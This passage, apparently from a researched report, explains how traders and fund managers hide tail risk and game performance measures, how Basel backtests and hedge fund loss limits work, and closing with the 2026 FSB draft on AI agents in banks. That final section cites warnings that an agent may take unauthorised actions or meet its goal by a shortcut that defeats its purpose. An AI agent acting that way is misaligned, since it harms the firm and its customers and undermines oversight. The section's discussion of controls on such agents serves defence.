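| 1 | 1 | $24m | $250m |
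| 2 | 2 | $48m | $500m |
| 3 | 4 | $96m | $1bn |
| 4 | 8 | $192m | $2bn |

The trader earns $168m in three years without a loss, then loses $2bn in the fourth, almost 12 times as much. If the bank had never raised the limit, the trader would have earned $72m and then lost $250m, about three and a half times as much. Doubling the limit makes the loss larger the later it comes, but no more likely.

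### How managers without skill can copy those with it

The returns of Lo's fund depended on what its puts brought in. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young showed that a manager with no skill can choose the record he wants in advance and have a good chance of producing it.

Foster and Young (2007), in *Hedge Fund Wizards*, describe a manager called Oz who raises $100m and promises to beat the 4% return on government bills by 10 percentage points. He finds an event that the market prices as having a 10% chance of happening, such as a very strong hurricane hitting Florida. He sells 110 million options that each pay $1 if it happens, and collects $11m for them. He then puts $110m into government bills, enough to cover everything he could owe, and keeps $1m for expenses.

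In nine years out of ten, the event does not happen and the fund reports a gain of about 15%. Oz takes 2% of the fund and 20% of the gain above the benchmark, which leaves him with more than $3m after expenses. If the event happens, his investors lose almost everything. He has a 59% chance of going five years without the event.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) turns this into a theorem. Suppose a manager wants to finish the year with *x* times what the benchmark would have given him. For each dollar in the fund, he sells options that cost him *x* dollars if they pay out, and collects *x* – 1 dollars for them. If the price is fair, the probability of having to pay is:

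(*x* – 1) ÷ *x* = 1 – 1/*x*

His fund therefore has a 1/*x* chance of surviving the year. If he wants to beat the benchmark by 10% a year, *x* is 1.1, and the fund has a 91% chance of surviving one year and a 38.6% chance of surviving ten. Until it collapses, his returns are identical to those of a skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 10% every year, and he can produce them without knowing how the skilled manager does it.

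Foster and Young estimate that a mimic who starts with $100m and charges the usual fee of 2% of the fund and 20% of excess returns can expect to collect at least $40m over ten years. This estimate allows for the chance of collapse and is about half of what the skilled manager would earn.

The theorem assumes that the mimic can sell enough options at a fair price without significant trading costs, that investors see his returns but not his positions, and that his fee never falls below zero. It also assumes that the skilled manager never does worse than the benchmark, although real skill is less reliable. A bank can see its traders' positions, so it can remove the condition that positions are hidden.

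Some evidence suggests that real funds carry this kind of risk. Foster and Young cite research by Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik, who found that the returns of many share-based hedge funds resemble those from selling puts on the S&P 500. Foster and Young say this doesn't prove that the managers intended it.

### Measures that are harder to game

A manager whose pay or trading limit depends on his Sharpe ratio can raise the ratio without earning higher returns. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002), Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues worked out which combinations of options give the highest expected ratio.

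A manager can also make a fund look less risky by misreporting prices. Suppose a fund gains 8% in one month and loses 2% in the next. If its holdings rarely trade, the manager has some freedom in valuing them and can report 3% for both months, which keeps the average the same but removes the fluctuations. Smoothing returns this way makes them depend on the previous month's, so Lo suggests checking for that pattern. He found it to a significant degree in 8 of 12 hedge funds and none of 10 mutual funds, which mostly hold shares that trade every day. The pattern can also arise simply because holdings are hard to sell, so it is a reason to check the prices but doesn't prove manipulation.

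Another of Lo's checks compares a fund's returns when the market rises with its returns when the market falls. In the late 1990s, an index of hedge funds that bought emerging-market shares rose 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500, but fell 1.49% for each 1% fall. An average of the two would have hidden most of the risk. The check works only if the record includes some market falls, and it would reveal nothing about a fund with 36 identical monthly gains.

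The same economists looked for a score that a manager cannot expect to raise without real information, in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They showed that one exists under certain conditions and that it resembles the average of a power utility function, which economists use to describe how much investors dislike risk. For returns *r* above the safe rate, and a degree of risk aversion *A*, it is in essence:

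score = ln(average of (1 + *r*)^(1 – *A*)) ÷ (1 – *A*)

When *A* is more than 1, a large loss lowers the score by much more than a gain of the same size raises it. Suppose that our trader has $1bn of capital, so that he gains 0.2% in a good month and loses 25% in a bad one. With *A* at 3 and a safe return of zero, his yearly results are:

| Record | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 36 clean months | 2.4% | 2.4% |
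| 100 months, one with a loss | –0.6% | –2.3% |

The score penalises the loss more heavily than the average does, but before the loss it is just as favourable. "Manipulation-proof" means that an uninformed manager can't raise his expected score. That expectation includes records that end in a crash as well as those that don't, but a bank looking at one clean record can't see the others. The guarantee also depends on choosing *A* so that a manager with no special information would do best by holding the benchmark.

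*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) notes that some performance measures are safe from manipulation, but concludes that any pay scheme meant to reward superior results can be gamed. If a fund loses everything, the manager's score on such a measure falls to minus infinity, but his pay can't fall much below zero.

Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, builds on the same score to calculate the cost of tail risk. This still requires an estimate of the loss that has not happened yet.

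### Why a skilled trader might gamble too

Hiring skilled traders may not prevent hidden risk-taking. Foster and Young's mimics have no skill, but *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) describes managers who can make money honestly and may still prefer trades that lose money on average. In the model, investors infer a manager's skill from her returns, and she can temporarily manipulate their opinion by taking hidden tail risk. This is more tempting if she is impatient, if her strategy would work just as well with more money, and if it earns a lot for the risk it takes.

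Better strategies make gambling more tempting. A manager who could run ten times as much money has good reason to reach that point quickly, while one whose strategy works only on a small scale gains little from a better reputation because she can't use the extra money. A bank could face the same problem with its best traders if it raises their limits based on a short record.

Managing more money can also be worth more to a manager than his bonus. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016), in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, estimated that at the average hedge fund, the prospect of earning higher future fees by attracting more money is at least 1.4 times as strong an incentive as the manager's performance fee and own stake combined. On that estimate, changing the fee and the stake affects at most 42% of his total incentive. A bank trader's situation is only roughly similar, but he too may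 care more about next year's limit than this year's bonus.

Success doesn't necessarily make a manager more careful. In *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015), also a theoretical model, star funds use their status to charge more and expose investors to tail risk. Managers with poor results may struggle to attract money again, which gives managers a reason to avoid even one ordinary bad year.

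### Deferred bonuses and clawbacks

A bank can hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if the trades lose money, or claw back money it has already paid. This works reasonably well when losses appear on a predictable schedule. Most bad loans show up within a few years, so a loan officer who waits three years for her bonus will bear some of the cost of careless lending.

Deferring pay is much less effective against a loss that may take decades to arrive. Suppose our trader receives 10% of his profits, and the bank holds all of it back until the end of the third year. He has a 70% chance of reaching that point without a loss and collecting $16.8m. The bank would have to wait 69 months, almost six years, for his chance of collecting to fall to 50%.

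Foster and Young tested several versions of this remedy. Many funds have a high-water mark, which means the manager earns a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak. A mimic who keeps the fund in safe bonds between option sales sets a new peak every year until the collapse, so the rule never reduces his bonus. After a collapse, he can close the fund without having to recover the losses.

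They then postponed the whole bonus for ten years. In their example, the mimic starts with $100m and beats a 5% bond return by 10% a year. They put the expected bonus at $43.3m, but their formula gives what he receives if the fund survives. The chance of that is 38.6%, so a manager with no skill can still expect a bonus of about $16.7m, on top of his annual management fees.

Requiring the manager to invest his own money in the fund doesn't solve the problem either. If the options are fairly priced, his stake neither gains nor loses on average, so it deters him only if he dislikes the risk. He may also be able to offset that risk with trades outside the fund.

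If managers are penalised for poor results by losing a deposit when the fund collapses, any deposit large enough to keep out a mimic also keeps out a skilled manager. If the deposit is $10m and a skilled manager could double her own money while it is held, she gives up the $10m she would have earned with it, so she takes the job only if the fee is above $10m. A mimic has a 50% chance of surviving long enough to match her record and earn the fee, and a 50% chance of losing the $10m, so he also takes the job only if the fee is above $10m.

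This argument is less damaging for a bank than for an investor choosing a hedge fund. Foster and Young treat the manager as indifferent to risk because he can start several funds with separate bets. A bank trader has one job and usually can't spread his risk this way. He may also fear prison or the end of his career more than the loss of a bonus. The bank can also see his positions, and *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes only that deferral and clawbacks will fail without such transparency.

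Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful about contracts. To discourage gambling, they propose that a manager's pay dates should depend on her cumulative performance. Foster and Young ask whether returns alone can separate skilled managers from the rest, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Makarov and Plantin's contract works within a model, but a bank would have to keep to its terms for years while rivals offered the same trader cash.

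The evidence from the cases is thin. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, penalties for default worked less well when the researchers deferred the payment. People seem to discount money they have to wait for, which weakens both the reward of a deferred bonus and the threat of losing it. JPMorgan recovered some pay after its 2012 loss, but this compensated shareholders for very little of the loss. This one case can't show how many other traders the threat of losing pay restrained.

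### Inspecting positions and stress tests

A risk officer who saw the positions of Capital Decimation Partners would have understood the fund at once, because it held little besides puts it had sold. Lo therefore invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which is hard to understand even though it discloses everything it owns.

The second fund borrows to hold shares in 500 companies and sells no options. It buys more of a company's shares when the price falls and sells when it rises. When the share price of one company, XYZ, fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. When the price recovered to $41.25, the fund held 2,441. These trades look like those of a manager who buys shares when they are cheap.

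The purchases follow a formula that reproduces the gains and losses from selling a two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike price of $25. By Lo's figures, the seller of such a put would have received less than $15,000 and could have lost up to $250m. Lo concludes that "total position transparency does not imply risk transparency".

An ordinary stress test can miss this risk. If the fund holds 7,057 shares at $40 and the risk team assumes that the price halves overnight, the estimated loss is:

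7,057 × $20 = $141,000

But if the price slides to $20 over many months and the manager keeps following his formula, he will own millions of shares on the way down. His loss will be close to what the seller of the put would owe:

10,000,000 × ($25 – $20) = $50m

To find it, the risk team has to simulate what the trader will do as prices change. The team can ask for his trading rule and check his past orders against it. A firm limit on the number of shares helps even if he lies about the rule. If the fund could never hold more than 100,000 XYZ shares, it could not lose $50m on them.

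A risk team that tests only for falls in share prices would not have asked Oz about hurricanes. But the bank can add up the most he could owe on the options he has sold without imagining what event might cause the loss. Oz's contracts commit him to paying up to $110m, however unlikely the event seems. Some contracts have no upper limit, such as an option that obliges the seller to deliver shares at a fixed price however high the market goes. The bank can ban these or require the trader to buy protection that caps the loss.

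Inspection takes time and skill, and it works only if the bank acts on the findings. JPMorgan's risk specialists had an estimate of a possible $6.3 billion loss in early 2012, and MF Global's directors knew which bonds Corzine held.

### Concealment, self-deception and luck

Foster and Young argue that investors lose the same amount whether a manager is a con artist or wrongly believes he can outsmart the market, so the difference hardly matters to them. It matters more to a bank, because a control that stops one kind of manager may not stop the other.

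A self-deceived trader sells puts openly because he thinks the market exaggerates the chance of a crash. He will answer questions about his positions honestly, so inspection works well on him. Deferred pay hardly affects him because he doesn't expect the loss and so expects to collect every bonus. Several good years may strengthen his belief, as they strengthen his manager's.

A trader who knows what he is hiding is more likely to respond to a clawback or the threat of prosecution. But he will also disguise his positions, perhaps in the way the second fund did, so the bank can't rely on his description of them and needs independent prices and its own simulation.

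After a large loss, the two can be hard to tell apart. A manager like Oz can always say that he judged the odds differently from the market. The bank can make this easier to judge by having each trader write down in advance what could cause his largest loss and how large it could be. If the loss then comes from something he left out, he has to explain why he left it out. If he described it accurately and his manager approved it, the manager shares the responsibility.

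A trader can also have a good record through luck, without any hidden tail risk. Lo calculates that the best of 30 funds with no skill will have a Sharpe ratio of 2.04 on average, slightly higher than that of Capital Decimation Partners. If that figure covers one year, the best of the 30 would average only about 0.7 over eight years. A longer record therefore helps to expose ordinary luck, but it does little to reveal tail risk, because the rare large loss may not happen for decades.

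### A cap on size whatever the record

The remaining reply is to limit what a trader can lose however good his results are. Suppose the bank thinks that half of its traders with steady profits gain $2m a month with no hidden risk, while the other half have the 1% chance of losing $250m. After 36 clean months, the probability that a given trader has the hidden risk is:

(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%

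Three perfect years have lowered it only from 50% to 41%. Even so, the bank should expect to make about $1m a month from this trader, and eight times as much if it raises his limit eightfold. On these numbers, a bank that cared only about its average profit would raise the limit.

The cap should therefore depend on the loss the bank could survive. If the bank is willing to lose at most $500m through one trader, his position should be no more than twice its original size, even after ten years without a large loss. Thirty-six good months are evidence of how he usually performs and may justify a larger bonus, but they don't reduce how much the bank would lose in a bad month.

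A trader can earn more room to trade by reducing the worst possible loss. When Lo's fund sold its first puts with a strike of 360, it could also have bought the same number with a strike of 340. That would have capped the cost of settling the two sets together at $4.6m, however far the index fell. The extra puts would have used up part of the premium, so the fund's record would have looked less impressive.

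A fixed cap will sometimes hold back a trader who is as good as he looks, and he may leave for a bank that trusts his record. If his trades carry no hidden risk, the bank makes $168m less in the fourth year by keeping him at his original size than it would under the eightfold limit.

Separate limits on each trader also leave the bank exposed if many traders are betting against the same event. Lo gives an example of two funds whose returns are unrelated except in a catastrophe that hits both, which has a probability of 0.1%. He assumes that the catastrophe's effect has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary results. The overall correlation between the funds is then only about 0.01, so they appear to diversify each other almost perfectly, but their correlation during the catastrophe is about 0.91.

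The bank therefore also needs to limit how much all its traders together could lose in the same crash, much as it needs to limit its total lending to the suppliers of a single carmaker.

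## Rules that raise and cut limits by formula: bank risk models and hedge fund teams

Managers who judge each request for more authority on its merits can give too much weight to a good record or a strong personality. One alternative is to set in advance how authority will change with results. The Basel Committee uses such a rule to reward accurate risk forecasts by banks that calculate their own trading risk, and multi-manager hedge funds use one to reward their trading teams for profit.

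### Counting exceptions over 250 days

Since the late 1990s, banks have been able, with their supervisor's approval, to use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they need for trading. A lower VaR lets a bank hold larger positions with the same capital, so banks have a reason to prefer models that understate risk. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) therefore tied the capital requirement to the model's record.

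Each day the bank compares its trading result with the 99% VaR it forecast. A loss above the forecast is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the last 12 months, or about 250 trading days. A sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, requires banks to count exceptions in two ways, one using actual losses and the other using the hypothetical losses on the previous day's positions. Suppose a bank ends Monday with $100m of bonds and a VaR of $2.3m. On Tuesday morning its traders sell half the bonds, and the price then falls by 3%. The bank loses $1.5m, which is within its VaR. It would have lost $3m if it had kept all the bonds, so Tuesday is an exception on the hypothetical count only. The bank uses whichever count is higher over the year. Both counts leave out fees, because steady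 fee income could hide a fault in the model. A day with missing figures counts as an exception.

The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone (the current text calls yellow "amber"). The bank multiplies its modelled risk by a factor that depends on the zone.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Extra capital | Chance if the model is sound | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 2% of days |
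|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | None | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 1.70 | 13% | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 1.76 | 17% | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.83 | 22% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 1.88 | 25% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 1.92 | 28% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% | Under 0.1% | 3.0% |

In 1996 the multiplier ran from 3 to 4, so the penalties were almost the same in proportion. The penalties are meant to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed VaR on 2% of days. If results follow the bell curve, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 14% larger than the loss exceeded on 2% of days, which is close to the 13% penalty for five exceptions.

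Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone gets a higher multiplier unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic. A bank with no exceptions keeps the ordinary multiplier, however long its clean record lasts.

### How much one year of exceptions can prove

The probabilities in the table, from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, show that the test is weak. A sound model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. If losses exceed a model's VaR twice as often as they should, the model has four or fewer exceptions in about 44% of years.

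Suppose half of all models are sound and the other half have this fault. After a year in the green zone, the chance that a given model is sound rises only from 50% to 67%:

0.892 ÷ (0.892 + 0.439) = 67%

A year with five or more exceptions is stronger evidence. It lowers the chance to 16%.

The committee chose three zones because any single threshold would either penalize many sound models or miss many faulty ones. Penalties that began at four exceptions would miss the faulty model in only 26% of years, but they would also fall on 24% of sound models. Penalties that began at seven would fall on hardly any sound models, but they would miss the faulty one in 76% of years.

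A longer record helps more. The faulty model has a 4% chance of staying green for four years in a row, compared with 63% for a sound one. By then, though, the bank may hold quite different positions or have replaced the model, as JPMorgan did in January 2012.

The count also doesn't measure the size of losses. If two banks each have a VaR of $10m, one that loses $11m on five days must hold 13% more capital, while one that loses $500m on a single day stays in the green zone. Under the 1996 framework, supervisors were meant to be more concerned about losses far above VaR, but could use their own judgement about how to respond.

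The newer rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which reflects the size of losses. But that average comes from the model, and the backtest still checks only how often losses exceed VaR.

The probabilities are valid only if exceptions are independent, which is least true in a crisis. When markets suddenly become more volatile, a model based on the calm months before may produce several exceptions in two weeks, all for the same reason. The committee allows supervisors some flexibility only in extraordinary circumstances. The European Central Bank used it in April 2020, after the first market falls of the pandemic had produced many exceptions, by temporarily lowering another part of the multiplier to offset the penalties.

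### Tests for each trading desk

A bank-wide count can hide one desk's bad model if other desks have good ones. The newer market risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, therefore also require tests of each desk. A desk that fails must use the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators.

A desk fails its backtest if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%. These thresholds are lenient. By the Basel Committee's own probabilities, a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times as often as they should, still has a 52% chance of staying at 12 or below. If the model's only fault is that it underestimates volatility, the 97.5% threshold adds almost nothing, because the desk should expect only about 21 exceptions at that level. The leniency keeps sound desks from failing by chance. If five exceptions were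 enough to fail, a bank with 50 sound desks could expect five of them to fail every year.

The profit and loss attribution test checks whether the risk model includes the factors that move the desk's profits. Risk models usually simplify. For example, one might value a company's bonds from government bond yields and leave out changes in the company's credit spread. The test compares 250 days of profits calculated by the risk model with the hypothetical profits calculated by the front office's pricing system.

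It uses two measures. The Spearman correlation ranks the days from worst to best under each system and compares the rankings. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two distributions. If the risk model shows losses above $1m on 10% of days and the pricing system shows them on 20%, the gap at that point is 0.10.

| Zone | Rank correlation | Largest gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
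| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | The desk may use its model |
| Yellow | Between the green and red thresholds on at least one measure, and red on neither | | The desk may use its model but needs extra capital |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | Above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

A desk in the red zone can use its model again only after it reaches the green zone and has met the backtesting requirement over the previous 12 months. If less than 10% of the bank's market risk capital comes from desks that qualify, the whole bank loses the use of its models.

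Well-hedged desks find the attribution test harder to pass. Suppose a desk's risk model captures daily profit movements with a standard deviation of $10m and misses unrelated movements with a standard deviation of $0.5m. The rank correlation will be above 0.99. If the desk then hedges nearly all of the $10m, so that the model captures $0.5m and still misses $0.5m, the correlation falls to about 0.69 and the desk is in the red zone. The desk has much less risk and its model is no worse, but it could pass again by removing its hedges.

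### Where the desk tests apply in 2026

Regulators have repeatedly delayed or softened these tests. Canada and Japan had adopted the new market risk standards by June 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), but the EU, the UK and the US are still in transition.

| Jurisdiction | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
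| EU | The new standards apply from 1 January 2027. Under the Commission's act of June 2026, banks would calculate the attribution test until the end of 2029, but failing it would not affect their capital. |
| UK | The new standardised approach starts in 2027 and the new internal model rules on 1 January 2028. |
| US | Regulators proposed new rules in March 2026 and had not finalised them at the start of December. |

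The Commission decided to suspend the attribution test because several desks had trouble passing it even where their models may not have been at fault. It also wanted to avoid putting EU banks at a disadvantage while other countries delayed. In August the EBA (2026) noted that the European Parliament and the Council were still scrutinising the act.

The act would also let a bank cancel any increase in capital that the new rules cause. The bank divides its requirement under the old rules by its requirement under the new ones, and multiplies the new requirement by the result:

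(old ÷ new) × new = old

The bank would hold the same capital as before and have to keep running its old calculations alongside the new ones. The EBA has suspended its plan to compare banks' results under the new internal models until it knows how many European banks will use them.

UK banks can keep their existing models until the end of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Draft Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026*. Finadium's *UK regulator consults on Basel 3.1 with FRTB delayed to 2028* reports that the British regulator justified the delay by citing uncertainty in other countries and saying that internal models matter most to large international trading firms.

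The US proposal makes the standardised measure the default. According to Simpson Thacher, only desks with prior approval could use their own models, and they would face quarterly tests of accuracy and conservatism. *Lazít a Fed* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in December that she expected final rules before the end of the year. The March version would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20%.

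The delays show a limit of rules like these. A bank can't persuade its supervisor to ignore a correlation of 0.69, but banks and governments can argue about whether 0.69 should count, and they have done so for years. The argument has also become less important, because the Commission reports that very few banks anywhere have adopted the new internal models, and a bank that uses the standardised approach has no model permission to lose.

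### Capital for hedge fund teams

Multi-manager hedge funds such as Millennium Management, Citadel and Point72 divide their money among many small teams, often called pods. Each team trades its own strategy, and a central risk group can see its positions every day. A team that makes money can expect more capital, but if it loses a set amount, the fund will cut its capital or close it.

The funds don't publish these terms, which can vary from team to team. Press reports have said for years that Millennium halves a team's capital after a loss of 5% and dismisses the team after a loss of 7.5%. Increases in capital after good results are less well documented and probably depend more on judgement.

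These tight limits let the firm hire people whose skill is uncertain. If the firm gives a team $1bn and closes it after a 7.5% loss, a bad team should cost the firm about $75m, as long as the team can sell before the loss gets much larger. A firm that borrows heavily to increase all its teams' returns needs this protection more than most.

### How often a good team hits the limit

A tight loss limit will also remove some good teams, and a simple formula shows how many. Suppose a team's average yearly profit is μ and the standard deviation of that profit is σ, both as a share of its starting capital. If results follow the bell curve, losses build up gradually and the positions stay the same size, the chance that the team will ever be down by L is:

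exp(–2μL/σ²)

The chance of losing L shrinks exponentially as L grows, because a team that loses 10% must first lose 5% and then lose another 5% from there. The second loss is as likely as the first, so the chance of losing 10% is the square of the chance of losing 5%. The chance shrinks faster for a team with higher average profits or steadier results.

Take a good team whose yearly return and volatility are both 5%:

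5% loss: exp(–2 × 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05²) = exp(–2) = 13.5%

7.5% loss: exp(–2 × 0.05 × 0.075 ÷ 0.05²) = exp(–3) = 5.0%

About one such team in seven will lose 5% at some point, and one in 20 will lose 7.5%. Most of the danger comes early, before the team has built up profits. The chance of losing 5% in the first year is about 9%.

| Team | Yearly return | Volatility | Ever loses 5% | Ever loses 7.5% |
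|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good team at half size | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Good team | 5% | 5% | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| Good team at double size | 10% | 10% | 36.8% | 22.3% |
| Weaker team | 2.5% | 5% | 36.8% | 22.3% |
| Team with no skill | 0% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The rule can take a long time to work on the team with no skill in the last row, which has only a 13% chance of losing 7.5% in its first year and a 50% chance within five years. A good team at double size is as likely to reach the limit as the weaker team, so the firm can't tell from the loss alone whether a team lacked skill or took too much risk.

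Halving the capital after a 5% loss makes the good team less likely to be dismissed. If the firm measures both losses against the original capital, the team's chance of ever losing 7.5% falls from 5% to 1.8%, because it trades at half size after losing the first 5%. But earning back that 5% takes two years on average instead of one.

These figures measure losses from the starting capital. If the firm measures them from the team's highest point instead, earlier profits no longer give the team more room for losses, and every team will reach the limit eventually. The good team would lose 7.5% from a peak after about eight years on average, and the team with no skill after a little more than two. Measuring from the peak exposes weak teams sooner, but a good team can also lose its capital after years of profit.

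### What each rule detects

| Problem | Basel backtest | Hedge fund loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Losses exceed VaR on 5% of days | Reaches five exceptions after about 100 trading days | Only if the losses add up to the limit |
| Losses exceed VaR on 2% of days | Often takes more than a year | Only if the losses add up to the limit |
| No skill at making money | Never | Often takes years |
| A large loss in one day | One exception | Immediately, but after the loss |
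| A rare loss that hasn't happened yet | Never | Never |

The backtest detects badly wrong models fastest, because it gets a new result every day. It does not measure whether the bank's trading is worth the risk, so a bank that loses a little money every day, but never more than its VaR, has a perfect record.

The loss limit is triggered by money the firm has already lost, whatever the cause, so it doesn't depend on a model. As a result, a firm that uses it misjudges individual teams more often. Suppose a firm hires equal numbers of good teams and teams with no skill, all with a volatility of 5%. Of the teams that lose 5% in their first year, about 22% will be good teams that were unlucky.

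A firm that can easily replace a team may reasonably accept this error rate. A bank can't accept it as readily in a business such as corporate lending, where a dismissed officer takes years of knowledge about borrowers with her.

Neither rule detects hidden tail risk in time. A team that sells insurance against a market crash can go overnight from a small profit to a loss far beyond 7.5%.

### How banks and traders adapt

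A bank can avoid exceptions by reporting a VaR that is too high. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, found only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at large Canadian banks, compared with the 74 expected from a 99% model. The banks may have been too cautious, or fees and intraday trading may have made their results look better than their positions alone would have. Overstating VaR is safer than understating it, but managers who set limits with an inflated VaR will not know how much risk they are taking.

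A trader near a loss limit can cut her positions, as the firm intends. With positions half the size, the good team is much less likely to lose 5%, but it also earns half as much. The best teams at a firm with tight limits may therefore leave much of their capital unused.

A trader who is very close to the loss limit may be tempted to gamble. A good team that has lost 7% and is already trading at half size has about a two-in-three chance of eventually losing the remaining 0.5% it is allowed, even if it keeps trading well. The risk group can prevent a last large bet only by limiting the size of positions as well as the loss.

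Limits can also make many teams sell at once. If several firms' teams own the same shares and a price fall pushes some over their limits, their sales lower the price further and push other teams to their limits. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggested that something similar caused sudden losses at funds that trade shares by computer. They thought one or more large portfolios had been sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash. In their simulation, a typical strategy lost nearly 7% in three days and regained almost 6% on the fourth. A team that had to cut its positions on the third day would have taken most of the loss and missed much of the recovery.

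### Whether past results predict later ones

Giving more capital to successful teams makes sense only if their success tends to continue. In *Do Hot Hands Exist among Hedge Fund Managers?*, Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov (2010) found that good results did continue among the best hedge funds, after adjusting for closed funds and out-of-date prices, but found little evidence that poor results continued among the worst. This weakens the case for dismissing teams after losses, although findings about hedge funds may not apply to teams within a firm.

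Evidence on decisions to hire and fire managers is less encouraging. Goyal and Wahal (2008) studied about 3,400 pension funds and similar investors in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*. These investors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten the market but did not go on beating it. Investors that replaced a manager would have done about as well by keeping the one they fired.

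A multi-manager fund should be able to do better than a pension fund, because it sees every trade and can separate a team's own results from general market movements. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does, because the funds don't publish the records of the teams they dismissed, and a firm's overall profits also depend on its hiring, borrowing and costs.

The case for cutting capital after a loss doesn't depend on whether performance persists. Even if the loss was bad luck, the cut limits how much more the firm can lose. Adding capital after a gain has no such justification. If the gain was luck, the extra capital only makes the firm's next loss larger. A team that earns 5% on $1bn and then has its capital raised to $2bn needs to lose only 2.5% to wipe out its gain.

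## AI agents in banks: the 2026 international guidance and the banks' own limits

Banks wrote their limits and approval rules for people, and AI agents now do some of the same work. Financial firms use agents to detect fraud, answer customers and handle back-office tasks. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. More than half of these users were still running pilots.

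An agent's authority consists of its permissions, which determine the systems it can open, what it can do there, and up to what amount. A bank can set these much as it sets a trader's limits. But many controls on staff also depend on the employee having a salary, a reputation and a career to lose, and an agent has none of these. In 2026 regulators and banks began to work out which controls still make sense for agents.

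### The June draft

On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft lists 12 practices that financial firms can choose from. The practices are not binding, although the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them.

The FSB warned that an agent may do things nobody authorised, or find a shortcut that meets its stated goal but defeats the purpose. An agent can also take hundreds of steps to complete one task and go wrong at any of them. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 300 steps is:

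1 – 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

Someone who sees only the payment at the end may not notice that the agent misread an invoice at step 40.

For agents that carry out financial transactions, the draft suggested controls familiar to any payments department. One or two people would approve transactions above a certain value. The agent would have no direct access to payment systems, so a person would have to execute the transactions it prepared. The bank would keep an audit trail. The FSB also wanted the staff who monitor an agent to be different from those who designed it, which is segregation of duties applied to software.

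The FSB also suggested that banks investigate approvers who consistently accept an agent's recommendations unchanged, and that they define triggers for changing the form of oversight when performance changes. For example, staff might spot-check an agent that matches invoices as long as they correct fewer than 1% of the sampled decisions. If the figure rose above 2%, a person would approve every match. The FSB gave no thresholds of its own and did not say how long a good record an agent would need before a bank relaxed its supervision.

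### Why a limit on each payment is not enough

An approval threshold restrains a clerk partly because clerks are slow. The table compares a clerk and an agent that both send payments of $9,900 when payments of $10,000 or more need approval.

| | Clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time per payment | 5 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Payments in an hour | 12 | 1,800 |
| Total sent in an hour without approval | $118,800 | $17.8m |

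The agent could do this by mistake, for example by misreading a supplier's file and paying every line twice. A bank can prevent most of the damage by also capping the total the agent can pay in a day. With a daily cap of $250,000, the payment system would block the agent after 25 payments, or 50 seconds. A limit on running time helps less, since the agent could still send almost $3m in ten minutes.

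The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together. A hundred copies, each capped at $250,000, could send $25m, and if they run on the same model with the same instructions, they may all make the same mistake at once. Banks already add up loans to related companies for a similar reason.

Setting the threshold very low creates a different problem, because the bank records more approvals but probably checks each payment less carefully. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 payments a day and 5% of them need approval. At four minutes each, the 100 approvals take one person nearly seven hours. If the bank lowers the threshold so that 20% need approval, the same person has one minute for each of the 400 payments.

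A bank also can't easily tell from approval rates whether an approver is paying attention. If one proposal in 200 is wrong on average, even a perfect approver has a 37% chance of finding nothing to reject in 200 cases. The FSB's suggestion to investigate approvers who never change anything is a reasonable start, but some of those approvers will have done their job well. A bank could learn more by adding 20 false invoices to the queue. A careful approver might catch 18 of them, while someone who approves everything would catch none.

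### What changed in October

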